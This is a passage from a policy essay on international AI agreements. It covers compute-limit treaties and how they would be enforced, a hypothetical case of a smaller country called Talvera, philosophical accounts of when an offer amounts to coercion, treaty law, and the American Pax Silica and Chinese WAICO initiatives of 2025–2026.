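| | Draft agreement on superintelligence | Conditional AI safety treaty |
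|---|---|---|
| Limit | No training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP | Audits above a threshold that national safety institutes would set |
| Who checks | A technical body, with separate American and Chinese efforts | Public safety institutes and accredited private auditors |
| Who decides on a breach | A council of the United States and China | Safety institutes judge the risk of each model |
| Consequence | More monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions or force | The government concerned pauses development |
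| What members get | Supervised use of AI chips and easier trade in them | No specific benefit beyond greater safety |

Under the superintelligence agreement, members would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared data centers. A member that suspected another of cheating would first notify it. The accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. An accuser unsatisfied with the explanation could ask the council for an inspection, and the accused would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's order.

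If the council found a breach, it could require more monitoring, make the country give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls "protective actions". These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centers. A member could also take such action itself if it had credible evidence, and the council would review the action afterwards. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still be attacked later.

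These procedures would work against Talvera but not against either of the two leaders. The council decides by consensus, so China could block an inspection on its territory, and the United States could block a finding that it was in breach. Each leader would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies and its ability to retaliate.

Members would benefit mainly by keeping things that outsiders lose. They could run existing AI models, own supervised data centers and buy chips from one another with a presumption of approval, while sales to outsiders would normally be refused. According to Scher and colleagues, one incentive to join is that members could make and own chips without a protective response from other states. But a presumption of approval would only allow a company to sell, not require it to. If no American company wanted to sell to Talvera, or the price was too high, Talvera would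 have no claim against anyone.

The conditional treaty has milder enforcement, because each government would be responsible for pausing development on its own territory. This is easier for governments to accept, but it depends on them acting against their own leading companies. Scholefield and colleagues consider benefit-sharing and trade the most promising incentives for joining, and cite research finding that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement. However, their list of provisions includes neither incentive. The treaty would require little of a government with no frontier developers, but it would also give that government little reason to sign.

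### What a recipient can do if the coalition fails to deliver

The coalition can punish a breach by stopping deliveries or switching off access, but the recipient has no comparable way to make the coalition resume them. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze the reactors that could give it plutonium. In return, the United States was to arrange two safer reactors, with a target date of 2003, and supply 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until the first was ready. Inspectors could confirm the freeze, but the new reactors fell years behind schedule. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Both sides had a grievance, but no tribunal had the power to rule on either, and nobody ever finished the new reactors.

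Courts have done little to enforce the nuclear powers' other promises either. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, brought claims at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's general jurisdiction. In 2016 the court dismissed those three cases without deciding whether the countries had broken any duty.

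Arbitration can fill part of this gap if both sides agree to it in advance. A ruling establishes who broke the agreement, which helps other countries decide whether to trust the coalition. But a small country can win and still get little, as Antigua and Barbuda did when it challenged American restrictions on online gambling at the World Trade Organization. In 2007 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by suspending up to $21 million a year of its obligations on American intellectual property, but the United States did not open its market. In a dispute over an AI agreement, the United States would probably also say that national security justified suspending its commitments and that no outsider may judge this. The agreement should therefore let arbitrators award compensation from a deposit even in that case.

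Graduated suspension would give both sides time to correct mistakes. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran offers a model. A complaint went through at least 35 days of talks before the complaining country could suspend its own commitments and notify the Security Council. UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted, so no country could protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. But when the United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, Iran had no way to reverse them and could only stop keeping its own commitments, which it began to do a year later.

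An AI agreement could similarly require notice, an inspection and a hearing before each step, and limit the first steps to benefits connected with the alleged breach. A coalition would reasonably insist on an exception for emergencies, such as someone using a model to make a weapon. An emergency suspension should last only a few days unless an arbitrator extends it. Otherwise, the coalition could call every suspension an emergency.

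Collective retaliation can protect a country that is too small to retaliate alone. Suppose a leader spends 4 a year sharing benefits with each of five countries and values each year's gains at 90 percent of the previous year's. Cooperation from Talvera is worth 3 a year to the leader, and cooperation from each of the other four is worth 5. Talvera alone cannot make the leader keep its promise, because the leader spends more on Talvera than it gets back. But all five together bring the leader a net gain of 3 a year, which is worth 27 today, counting from next year. If all five would stop cooperating when the leader cheated any one of them, the leader would lose that 27 by cheating and save at most 20, even if it cheated all five at once. However, the other four would have to give up their own benefits to punish a breach against Talvera, which they will probably do only if they expect the leader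 to cheat them next.

A country that controls a scarce input can apply pressure faster and without depending on allies. In October 2025 China announced broad new controls on rare earths, metals that many electronics and weapons makers need. Three weeks later it agreed to suspend them for a year, and the United States suspended a new rule that had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China could do this because it dominates the processing of these metals, but most recipients control nothing comparable.

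If the devices that Aarne and Petrie describe ever became trustworthy, they could strengthen the recipient's position. The coalition could install a model on chips in Talvera. Talvera could use the model privately but not copy it, and the coalition could not withdraw it. At present, any model that the coalition cannot withdraw is also one that the recipient can leak. Chips could also run on a license from any one of several governments, such as the United States, Japan and India, so that they would stop only if all of them refused to renew. This would protect Talvera if it quarreled with Washington, but also if it cheated and one of those governments was willing to overlook it.

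### An alleged breach in Talvera

Suppose Talvera has negotiated location checks, the notice periods in Scher and colleagues' draft, and an arbitration panel backed by a deposit. In the second year, 400 of the national company's 5,000 chips stop responding to the location signals. The company says a cooling failure forced it to switch them off. American officials suspect it has sold them to a Chinese firm.

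The officials should not yet be confident that the recipient has diverted chips. Suppose that one recipient in twenty diverts chips in a given year, and that the remote check raises an alarm for 90 percent of those that do and 10 percent of those that don't. Only about a third of alarms would then come from real diversion. If a site visit catches 90 percent of real cases and gives a false positive for only 2 percent of honest recipients, a second positive result would raise the probability of diversion to about 95 percent. That extra information would be well worth waiting a week for.

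Talvera acknowledges the complaint the next day and lets inspectors in before the week is over. They find 280 of the chips switched off in a damaged hall. The other 120 are missing, and shipping records show that a manager sold them to a reseller abroad.

The coalition considers this a breach, whoever arranged it, because Talvera promised to keep the chips secure. A mild response might also encourage other recipients to be careless. Talvera's government considers it a theft that it helped to uncover, and worries that Washington will use it as a pretext to demand more. The missing chips are worth about $4 million at 2025 prices. If they were H100s, training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP would take them almost 27 years, but a buyer could immediately use them to run an existing model.

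The coalition could stop new chip deliveries for 60 days, which would cost Talvera about $8 million in lost benefits. If it also cut off the models that hospitals and ministries depend on, the cost would be nearly $600 million by the earlier estimate, or about $400 million if Talvera had a backup ready. The arbitrators would have good reason to allow only the first measure. They could also order Talvera to replace its security manager, pay for an outside audit and prosecute the seller, and let deliveries resume once inspectors have counted every chip.

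If the coalition cuts off the models anyway, Talvera switches its hospitals to the backup and asks the panel for compensation. To cover 60 days, the deposit must hold about $400 million, half of what Talvera gains from the deal in a year. Talvera should also have the right to suspend its own obligations in the meantime, including the ban on Chinese-owned customers and its ministries' commitment to the American cloud company. The panel can award Talvera the money and release it from its promises, but cannot make the coalition turn the models back on.

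## Telling an offer from coercion

If a government signs an agreement only because the other side has made refusing unbearable, the agreement is fragile, since a later government will probably look for a way out.

Most philosophers who try to distinguish such pressure from a genuine offer start from Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969). On his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it, one party coerces another if it credibly says it will make an action less attractive and the other avoids the action partly for that reason. By this definition, a coalition has not coerced a government that defies it, though some later writers would still call the attempt coercive.

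Threats and offers can have the same form. "Your money or your life" might come from a robber or from a company selling the only cure for a disease. A proposal is a threat if the outcome the recipient likes less is worse than the baseline, meaning what the recipient would otherwise have had, and an offer if it is not. The robber is making a threat because a pedestrian who keeps her money normally gets home unharmed. A travel agent selling a vacation is making an offer, since customers who don't pay normally get no vacation.

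In the 1970s the philosopher Hillel Steiner coined the term "throffer" for a proposal that combines an offer with a threat. In his example, someone promises you £100 for killing a man and threatens to kill you if you fail. Offers, threats and throffers compare with the baseline as follows.

| Proposal | If the recipient accepts | If the recipient refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | Better off | No change |
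| Threat | Worse off | Even worse off |
| Throffer | Better off | Worse off |

### The dispute over the baseline

Nozick called the baseline the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. He illustrated the ambiguity with a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day promises to skip the beating if the slave does an unpleasant job. This is an offer compared with a usual day, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat a person. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer never to be beaten, so the proposal counts as a threat.

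In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer relies mainly on a moral baseline, which is how well off the recipient ought to be. In his view, a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient below that baseline, usually because the other party would violate the recipient's rights. The threat is coercive only if the recipient also has no reasonable choice but to give in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, though, Wertheimer allowed that different baselines suit different questions.

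David Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, objected that a moral baseline makes the question of coercion pointless. People who argue about whether employers coerce workers think they are arguing about freedom. With a moral baseline, they must first agree on what employers owe workers, which settles the important dispute before they can call an offer coercive.

Zimmerman kept the expected course of events as the baseline and argued that some genuine offers are coercive. He imagined a factory owner who kidnaps a man, leaves him on an island, and then offers him a terrible job there. The man would otherwise starve, so the job makes him better off and the proposal is an offer. It is coercive because the owner actively prevents him from taking a job on the mainland, which is feasible and which he strongly prefers. If a second factory owner finds the man on the beach and offers him the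 same job, that owner exploits him but does not coerce him.

The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that this disagreement may be mostly about words, since the kidnapping seems to be the coercive act rather than the job offer. Either way, anyone judging an offer has to look at what the coalition did before making it.

### Four kinds of offer

Suppose a recipient has 6 units without any deal, as Talvera did in the earlier example. The other figures below are also illustrative.

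| What the coalition does | Before | If the recipient accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives benefits on conditions | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Gives benefits on conditions and builds military superiority | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Restricts access, then offers it back for concessions | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Gives access freely, then adds conditions once the recipient depends on it | 6, then 10 with free access | 5 | −8 |

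The theories classify these cases differently.

| | Nozick | Steiner | Wertheimer | Zimmerman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional gift | Offer, unless the coalition owes the benefit | Offer | Offer, unless the coalition owes the benefit | Offer |
| Benefits and military superiority | Threat | Throffer | Threat if the coalition would violate the recipient's rights | Threat, or a coercive offer if the coalition would build the army anyway |
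| Access restricted, then offered back | Threat, unless the restriction was legitimate and has become normal | Threat, or an offer if the restriction counts as normal | Threat if the recipient had a right to buy | Coercive offer if the coalition restricted access to gain leverage |
| Free access, then conditions | Threat | Threat | Threat if the coalition owes continued access or notice | Threat |

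A conditional gift is the easiest case, provided it really is a gift. Zimmerman discusses a man who has owed money for years and promises to repay it if his creditor does an unpleasant job for him. The creditor may accept gladly, but the debtor is making him work for money he is already owed. If rich countries owe basic medical AI to poor ones, as Amodei's remarks on poverty suggest, a coalition that attaches political conditions to it is in the debtor's position.

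Some philosophers think that even a genuine offer can coerce if the recipient is desperate enough. Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* describes Joel Feinberg's example of a millionaire who will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the mother sleeps with him. Feinberg calls this coercive even though the millionaire did not cause the illness. A coalition that offered a vaccine during a pandemic in return for a vote at the United Nations would be making a similar offer.

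Pressure alone is an unreliable test of coercion because generous offers also exert a lot of it. In the illustrative figures, a recipient gains 3 units by accepting the conditional gift and only 2 by buying back its restricted access, yet the restriction seems much more coercive. A related view treats any withholding of property as coercion. *Are Markets Coercive?* points out that, by the same reasoning, a person who refuses to donate a kidney coerces the patient who needs it.

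When a coalition combines benefits with military superiority, as in the entente strategy, whether its proposal counts as an offer or as coercion depends on whether the army is part of the proposal. It seems fairer to judge the army and the offer together, because the same coalition chooses both. The coalition could say that it will build its forces whatever the recipient decides. The recipient would then have 2 units even if no deal had been offered, so an agreement worth 9 would look generous. But the slave owner can make the same argument about the daily beating.

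On Wertheimer's view, the army may still be legitimate. No country has a right to remain as strong as its neighbors, and a coalition facing an aggressive rival may be entitled to a stronger defense. But the coalition would violate the rival's rights if it planned to attack the rival merely for refusing to join. Amodei does not say when the coalition would use its forces, so his sketch does not settle whether the army is legitimate.

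Dennis and colleagues describe how a leading AI state could turn access into a bargaining tool. It first introduces controls on technology that would otherwise have spread through markets, then offers to ease them in return for agreements that mainly preserve its own lead. Zimmerman gives a closely parallel example of a dictator who takes away his subjects' civil liberties and returns them one at a time as rewards. In the table, the recipient gains 2 units by signing but is still 1 unit worse off than before the restriction.

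It matters to Wertheimer, but perhaps not to Zimmerman, whether the coalition had a right to restrict access. An editor gave Zimmerman two versions of a story about a car. In one, a thief takes a man's car and offers to return it if the man does an unpleasant job. In the other, the man had stolen the car, and its owner recovers it before making the same offer. Zimmerman was unsure whether the second offer was coercive. Export controls resemble the second story because governments are normally entitled to decide what their companies sell abroad, although a country that has been buying chips openly hasn't stolen anything.

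The intention behind an offer matters too. Zimmerman compares two prosecutors who each charge a suspect with drug trafficking and later offer a lesser charge. The first believes he can prove trafficking and thinks of the bargain only afterwards. The second has a weak case and brings the serious charge only to frighten the suspect into a deal. Zimmerman thinks only the second prosecutor's offer is coercive.

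The American Diffusion Rule, which would have limited the number of chips most countries could buy and raised the limit for those that signed a security agreement, could be seen as either an offer or coercion. It was closer to an offer if the US government set the limit because chips were leaking to China and the agreements would have stopped the leaks, and closer to coercion if the government set the limit to get countries to sign. One way to tell is to ask whether a government would keep a restriction even if nobody had anything to offer for its removal.

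A coalition can also prevent a recipient from buying elsewhere. Zimmerman thinks a seller who quietly buys up all the penicillin and then charges a sick man an outrageous price coerces him, but that charging the same price would only be exploitation if an accident had destroyed everyone else's penicillin. An American company that makes the best chips through skill has not prevented anyone from buying others. But the United States has enlisted Japan and the Netherlands in restricting exports of chipmaking technology, which blocks an alternative. This may be justified, but it makes any later offer to sell chips to China harder to describe as a simple gift.

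Free access that later becomes conditional has the best beginning of any case but the worst pressure. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading state could let others come to rely on its models and then threaten to revoke access unless they adopt certain policies. By then the recipient normally has 10 units, and refusing would take it to −8, which is 14 units below where it would be if it had never accepted the free access.

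Zimmerman borrows an example of a donor who has funded a college for years and threatens to stop unless it admits more women. The donor never had to give anything, and his cause is just, but his demand is still a coercive threat. Under Wertheimer's theory, a threat to stop giving is less likely to be coercive, because a country has no automatic right to keep receiving gifts. Still, a coalition that encourages hospitals to rely on its models plausibly owes them enough notice to switch.

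### Unfair terms without coercion

A deal can be unfair even if nobody has coerced anyone and both sides gain. In the earlier data-center example, the coalition would pay up to 6 units for a site that costs its host 1. Because three countries are competing to host the site, the coalition may pay only 1.1. The host then gains 0.1 and the coalition gains 4.9, or 98 percent of what the deal creates. Philosophers call it exploitation when the stronger side uses its bargaining position to keep nearly all the gains.

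Forbidding the deal would take away the host's 0.1 units, so it is better to improve the terms. The host could bargain jointly with the other two countries, or the coalition could agree to a minimum price. Coercion requires a different remedy, because the coalition has to remove the obstacle it created. If it threatened to cut off chips to any country that joined the group, it would have to withdraw that threat, not just offer a higher price.

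The philosopher Joan McGregor thinks superior bargaining power can itself be coercive, according to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. For this to happen, the weaker party must depend on the stronger one, and the stronger one must have influence over whether some serious harm occurs and choose to take advantage of this. On her view, a government that is the only source of a life-saving model could coerce a hospital system that needs it, even if the government did nothing to eliminate the competition.

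A government may also accept an offer without its people's consent. The philosopher Thomas Pogge, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Coercion*, argues that rich countries help autocrats stay in power by treating them as entitled to sell their countries' resources. The autocrat can spend the proceeds on weapons to control the population. An AI deal could strengthen an autocrat more directly if he traded minerals or electricity for better surveillance. He would have signed freely, but the people harmed by the deal would have had no say in it.

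### What countries without a say are owed

Countries outside the race also face risks they never agreed to. A biological weapon designed with AI could spread anywhere, and Dennis and colleagues note that it might do more harm in poor countries, which have fewer resources to respond. They cite a United Nations report on seven international AI governance initiatives outside the UN. The G7 countries, with 9 percent of the world's population, took part in all seven, while 118 countries took part in none.

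A developer that imposes a risk on people is not coercing them, because it demands nothing from them, but it may owe them compensation. Suppose, for illustration, that frontier development abroad creates a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a disaster that would cost Talvera $200 billion, half its annual national income of $400 billion. Talvera's expected loss is $200 million a year. If developers owe compensation for the risk, a quarter of the $800 million package belongs to Talvera whether it signs or not, and the coalition can fairly attach conditions only to the remaining $600 million.

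The developers could reply that Talvera also benefits from their work through cheaper software and new medicines. Those benefits might reduce what the developers owe Talvera, but they would not give the developers permission, just as selling cheap goods to people downstream does not give a factory permission to poison their river.

Several philosophers go further and argue that coercive international institutions owe something to those they govern. Nicole Hassoun thinks such institutions are legitimate only if the people subject to their rules can autonomously consent to them, so the institutions must ensure that people have the basic capabilities this requires. This suggests that a coalition that sets rules for Talvera's AI chips should at least help Talvera get the engineers and lawyers it needs to understand those rules.

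Kok-Chor Tan replies that any such duty is redundant, because rich countries must relieve severe deprivation anyway. He may be right about the poorest countries, but a claim based on risk is different from one based on need. A rich country with no AI industry has no claim based on poverty, but an AI disaster could hurt it as badly as any other country.

Money would not give these countries a say, either. Dennis and colleagues suggest that sharing governance could itself be a form of benefit-sharing. These countries have some reason to insist on this early. Wiaterek and Snoeij point out that poorer countries have given researchers access to their genetic resources but have usually not received the resulting benefits, such as pandemic-related products. A seat on the body that writes the terms would let them object before giving anything away.

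### When conditions are justified

Conditions can protect people outside the bargain as well as the coalition. If Talvera's neighbor lets criminals use a powerful model to attack computer networks, Talvera may suffer too. Each country might prefer to skip safety rules while others follow them, and conditional benefits give it a reason to follow them too.

A coalition has no duty to arm governments that reject its rules. If a country refuses inspections and the coalition withholds a model that could help design a weapon, the country is no worse off than before. Even pressure that counts as coercion can be justified. A police officer can justifiably tell a gunman to drop his weapon or be shot, and this is coercion, at least under theories such as Zimmerman's, in which coercion need not be wrong.

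Safety conditions can also be an excuse, or have unequal effects that nobody intended. Dennis and colleagues warn that well-meant safety measures can concentrate power in a few hands, and cite the lasting inequality that the Non-Proliferation Treaty created between countries with nuclear weapons and those without. It helps to ask whether each condition addresses the danger or serves the coalition's advantage. Talvera's package contains conditions of both kinds.

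| Condition | Danger it reduces | What the coalition gains besides safety | Fairer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standard for frontier models | Accidents and misuse | Little, if it follows the same standard | One standard for every member |
| American inspection of chips | Theft and diversion | Knowledge of who uses Talvera's computers | International inspectors who keep limited records |
| No customers with Chinese owners | Use of the chips by China's military | A weaker commercial rival | Screening based on the customer and the use |
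| No frontier training | Accidents, misuse and faster racing | One less future competitor | Permission to train under the coalition's own safety rules |
| Ten years with one American cloud company | Very little | A captive customer | Any company that passes the same security audit |

The cloud commitment fails the test because a security audit would reduce the danger just as well and burden Talvera less. The ban on Chinese-owned customers is harder to judge, as is the American rule of November 2026, which exempts data centers with an American parent company from its new license requirement. Ownership is a reasonable clue to risk if Washington can punish an American company more easily than a foreign one, but the exemption also brings business to American firms.

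A coalition might sincerely believe that its lead keeps everyone safe. Amodei comes close to this view when he argues that democracies need the upper hand. Under this belief, any condition that preserves the lead counts as serving safety, and no concession would be too large to demand. A recipient that does not share the belief has no reason to accept the argument. It can ask whether the coalition would find the same condition reasonable if China were ahead and demanded it for the sake of safety.

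### What international law forbids

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers two kinds of coercion. Under Article 51, a state's consent has no legal effect if someone obtained it through acts or threats against the state's representative, such as blackmail. Under Article 52, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the United Nations Charter. The United States has never ratified the convention, but Just Security, a legal forum, notes that Article 52 reflects customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the convention.

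Economic pressure generally does not count as coercion under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Institude's *From Multilateralism to Power Politics* explains that lawyers read the article narrowly, as covering only armed force. At the United Nations Conference on the Law of Treaties, which drafted the convention, 19 mostly developing countries proposed adding economic and political pressure. They dropped the amendment in exchange for the conference's *Declaration on the Prohibition of Military, Political or Economic Coercion*, which condemns such pressure but is not binding.

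The International Court of Justice took a similar approach in 1986, when Nicaragua complained that the United States had ended aid, cut imports of Nicaraguan sugar and imposed a trade embargo. The court found that these measures did not violate the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs. A coalition that withdrew AI access to win concessions would probably be acting lawfully, unless it had made a specific promise or a trade agreement prohibited the measure.

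The nearest recent parallel to dependence on AI is Ukraine's minerals agreement with the United States. TRT World Research Centre's *Coercion and Consequences* describes how an American threat to suspend military aid brought a reluctant Ukraine back to the negotiations, and asks whether such a threat could count as force under Article 52. On the usual narrow reading, it could not. Just Security also asks whether a state may profit from an unlawful situation that another state created. In Zimmerman's terms, such a state resembles a passer-by who charges a drowning man his life savings for rescue but did not push him into the water.

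In *Bombs for Bargains*, Najandimanesh (2026) asks whether a treaty that Iran signed under sustained military pressure could validly express its consent. The final bargain of the entente strategy might raise the same question. In a 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice said that declaring a readiness to use force is an unlawful threat if the use itself would be unlawful. The coalition's military superiority would not by itself make the bargain void, but a threat to attack a country because it kept developing AI probably would, unless the Security Council had authorized force or the coalition had a valid claim of self-defense.

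Even a recipient with a strong case for voiding a treaty might not want to use it, because voiding the treaty would also release the coalition from its promises. The convention also covers only treaties between states, so it does not help a ministry that has signed a contract with an American company. Recipients therefore have good reason to make sure the agreement itself protects their right to complain. Institude reports that American trade agreements with Cambodia and Malaysia limit those countries' use of the World Trade Organization's dispute system. Opinio Juris' *Unequal Treaties Revisited* (2026) argues that such agreements are unequal partly in who can still challenge the other side's measures.

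### Questions to ask about any offer

- What would the country have had if the coalition had done nothing, and does refusing leave it with less?
- Has the coalition blocked an alternative, and would it have done so without wanting something in return?
- Does the coalition already owe any of the benefits it is offering?
- If the country accepts and later wants to leave, will it have enough time to return to its fallback?
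- Which danger does each condition reduce, and would a milder condition work as well?
- Does the coalition follow the rules it asks others to follow?
- How much of the total gain does each side keep?
- Did the people who will bear the costs and risks have any part in writing the terms?

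## How governments have answered American and Chinese offers

By late 2026, a government that wanted help with AI could choose between two organized offers. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025, and China followed in July 2026 with the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The written terms of both require little of the countries that join. Kazakhstan joined both, and the State Department then drafted a letter to discourage other countries from doing the same.

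### What Pax Silica members sign

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration on December 12, 2025. Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026) lists them as the United States, Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Britain. The declaration covers the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centers and shipping. Its stated aims include reducing "coercive dependencies" and letting "aligned nations" deploy new technology at scale. The State Department said the partnership was "not about isolating others", according to an agency report carried by LatestLY.

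Published membership counts differ, mostly because they refer to different dates or documents.

| Date | Members of Pax Silica |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7 |
| June 2026 | 24, including the European Union and Kazakhstan |
| August to October 2026 | 25, after Italy joined in July |

The first and last figures come from ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, and the June figure comes from The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) lists eleven signatories at the launch, and the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists nine members, including the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). These higher counts probably include governments that attended the launch or signed later. The often-quoted figure of 35 is the number of signatories to a separate statement from June 2026,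 so at least ten of them were outside Pax Silica.

| Document | Signatories | What they get | What they undertake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 7, later 25 | A chance at joint projects and investments | To cooperate on supply chains and protect sensitive technology |
| Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, June 2026 | 35 | Shared plans for more investment and access to compute | To support regulation that favors innovation |
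| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 | A place in five working groups | To coordinate the protection of AI technology and infrastructure |

None of these documents seems to create a duty that one government could enforce against another. In the one-page June text, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, the signatories "plan to deepen cooperation" on supply chains, "intend to work together" on data centers and access to compute, and will "explore opportunities" to export AI jointly. They set no amounts, deadlines, or complaints procedure. The closest thing to a condition is their support for "pro-innovation" regulation, which is nearly the opposite of the common safety standard that O'Keefe's coalition would require.

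The 35 governments signed during the 18 days in June when the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models. Asked about the ban at the summit, a State Department representative told The National that American technology dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive". The signatories either expected the ban to be brief or signed for reasons other than access to the best models.

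The San Francisco Declaration of November 15 has fewer signatories. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, lists the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the UAE, but not the European Union or Kazakhstan. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026), the working groups will cover innovation policy, the adoption of advanced AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and technology security. The declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026).

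Signing Pax Silica did not protect Singapore from American export controls. The day after the ceremony, the Commerce Department released its new chip-license rule, which covers Singapore. Qatar, which signed the same text, got its chip deal a week later. The difference seems to come from each country's dealings with Washington. A country that joins Pax Silica mainly to get chips therefore has reason to seek a separate chip agreement.

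### What Pax Silica has delivered

Members can access shared investment opportunities in AI projects. In February 2026 the United States also announced a "concierge" service for foreign governments that want to buy American AI. The service may save a ministry some time, but it does not replace an export license or a promise of continued supply.

In March, the State Department said it intended to put $250 million in foreign aid, the largest sum it has announced, into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. It hoped private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add more. Bureaucracy Times searched public records and could not establish how much of the $250 million Congress had approved or the department had spent. The full amount equals about three hours of what the five largest American AI investors may spend in 2026.

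The department also wants to speed up shipments of AI goods through Panama. Under a project called Pax Pass, trusted shippers would get faster processing in return for verifying their cargo. The department offered up to $50 million for the system, although the public funding notice listed the total as $0. The cargo data could also help enforce export controls, so a country that joins would get faster customs clearance and give American officials a better view of where its chips go.

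The most visible project, a planned industrial hub in the Philippines about the size of 3,000 football fields, has also met the most visible opposition. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that protesters gathered outside the American embassy in Manila in August, and that tens of thousands of people were demonstrating against the hub by November. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the "Pax" in Pax Silica and Manila's Opportunity* argues that the initiative could also change regional security arrangements, including those of the Philippines. A Philippine government that wants closer security ties with Washington may accept terms that people living near the site would refuse.

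### China's offer

Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement establishing WAICO in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia among the founders, and bne IntelliNews' *Xi positions China to challenge US grip on global AI rules* (2026) adds Brazil. The group therefore includes large democracies as well as autocracies, and its members come from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe. But 102 countries and international organizations sent official representatives to that week's conference, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), so many governments probably attended without signing.

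WAICO has a more formal structure than Pax Silica. It is an intergovernmental organization with a founding agreement and a headquarters in Shanghai. But its stated purposes of promoting international cooperation and making AI beneficial, safe and fair are very general.

China itself made the specific promises. In his speech the day after the signing, Xi (2026) said that over five years China would give developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programs and seminars. He said it would also help 30 countries use a Chinese system that warns of dangerous weather, and set up centers for applying AI with six regional and political groups, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

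These promises are small but easy to check. If 130 developing countries shared the training places equally, each would get about eight a year. Recipients can count those places, but nobody can judge whether the signatories of the June statement have "explored" enough. China could keep its promise by offering only short courses, since a two-day seminar would presumably count the same as a year of study.

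Xi asked recipients for nothing specific in return, so his package is closer to ordinary aid than to a conditional offer. He did ask countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which in practice means opposing American export controls. Governments that accept Chinese training may later feel pressure to take that position at the United Nations. China also promises to respect different systems of government, which an autocratic government would probably find more attractive than Amodei's condition that recipients support promoting democracy.

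### The appeal and limits of Chinese open-weight models

For many countries, China's open-weight models are the most valuable part of its offer, and downloading them doesn't require joining WAICO. Xi presents them as an alternative for countries that cannot afford or easily access the leading proprietary systems. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the Shanghai conference, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says Xi is betting that developing countries will be priced out of the best American models and tired of following rules that others wrote. She thinks China has a rare chance to make much of the world dependent on its technology, because there are few cheap, open American alternatives.

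Schaefer is less sure about the organization. China's earlier attempts to set up bodies for governing technology have not been very successful, and she wants to see a wider range of countries join before she believes this one is making progress. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina doubts that China would put its promises of equality ahead of its political preferences. Her example is Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own data and minority languages to reduce its dependence on Chinese models. China says AI should respect every culture, but she finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that project.

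China may also restrict access to the AI models it now shares openly. Haidar (2026), in *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks*, reports that while Xi was promoting open models in July, his government was considering limits on foreign access to some of China's leading models. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies thinks it is unclear whether the government fears dangerous AI or wants to keep valuable know-how at home. Companies have their own reasons to stop releasing weights, since larger models cost more to train and selling access would bring in more money.

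Beijing does not seem to have imposed a general ban by early December, and the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro still came out in November. If it did impose limits, many countries considering an American offer would have a worse fallback. A government that had turned to China because it distrusted American promises would also learn that China can change its terms.

### Kazakhstan and the unsent letter

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica on June 25, 2026, when its AI minister signed the declaration in Washington. Three weeks later it became a founding member of WAICO. President Tokayev spoke second at the Shanghai conference, after Xi, and said that no country should remain "only a consumer of artificial intelligence".

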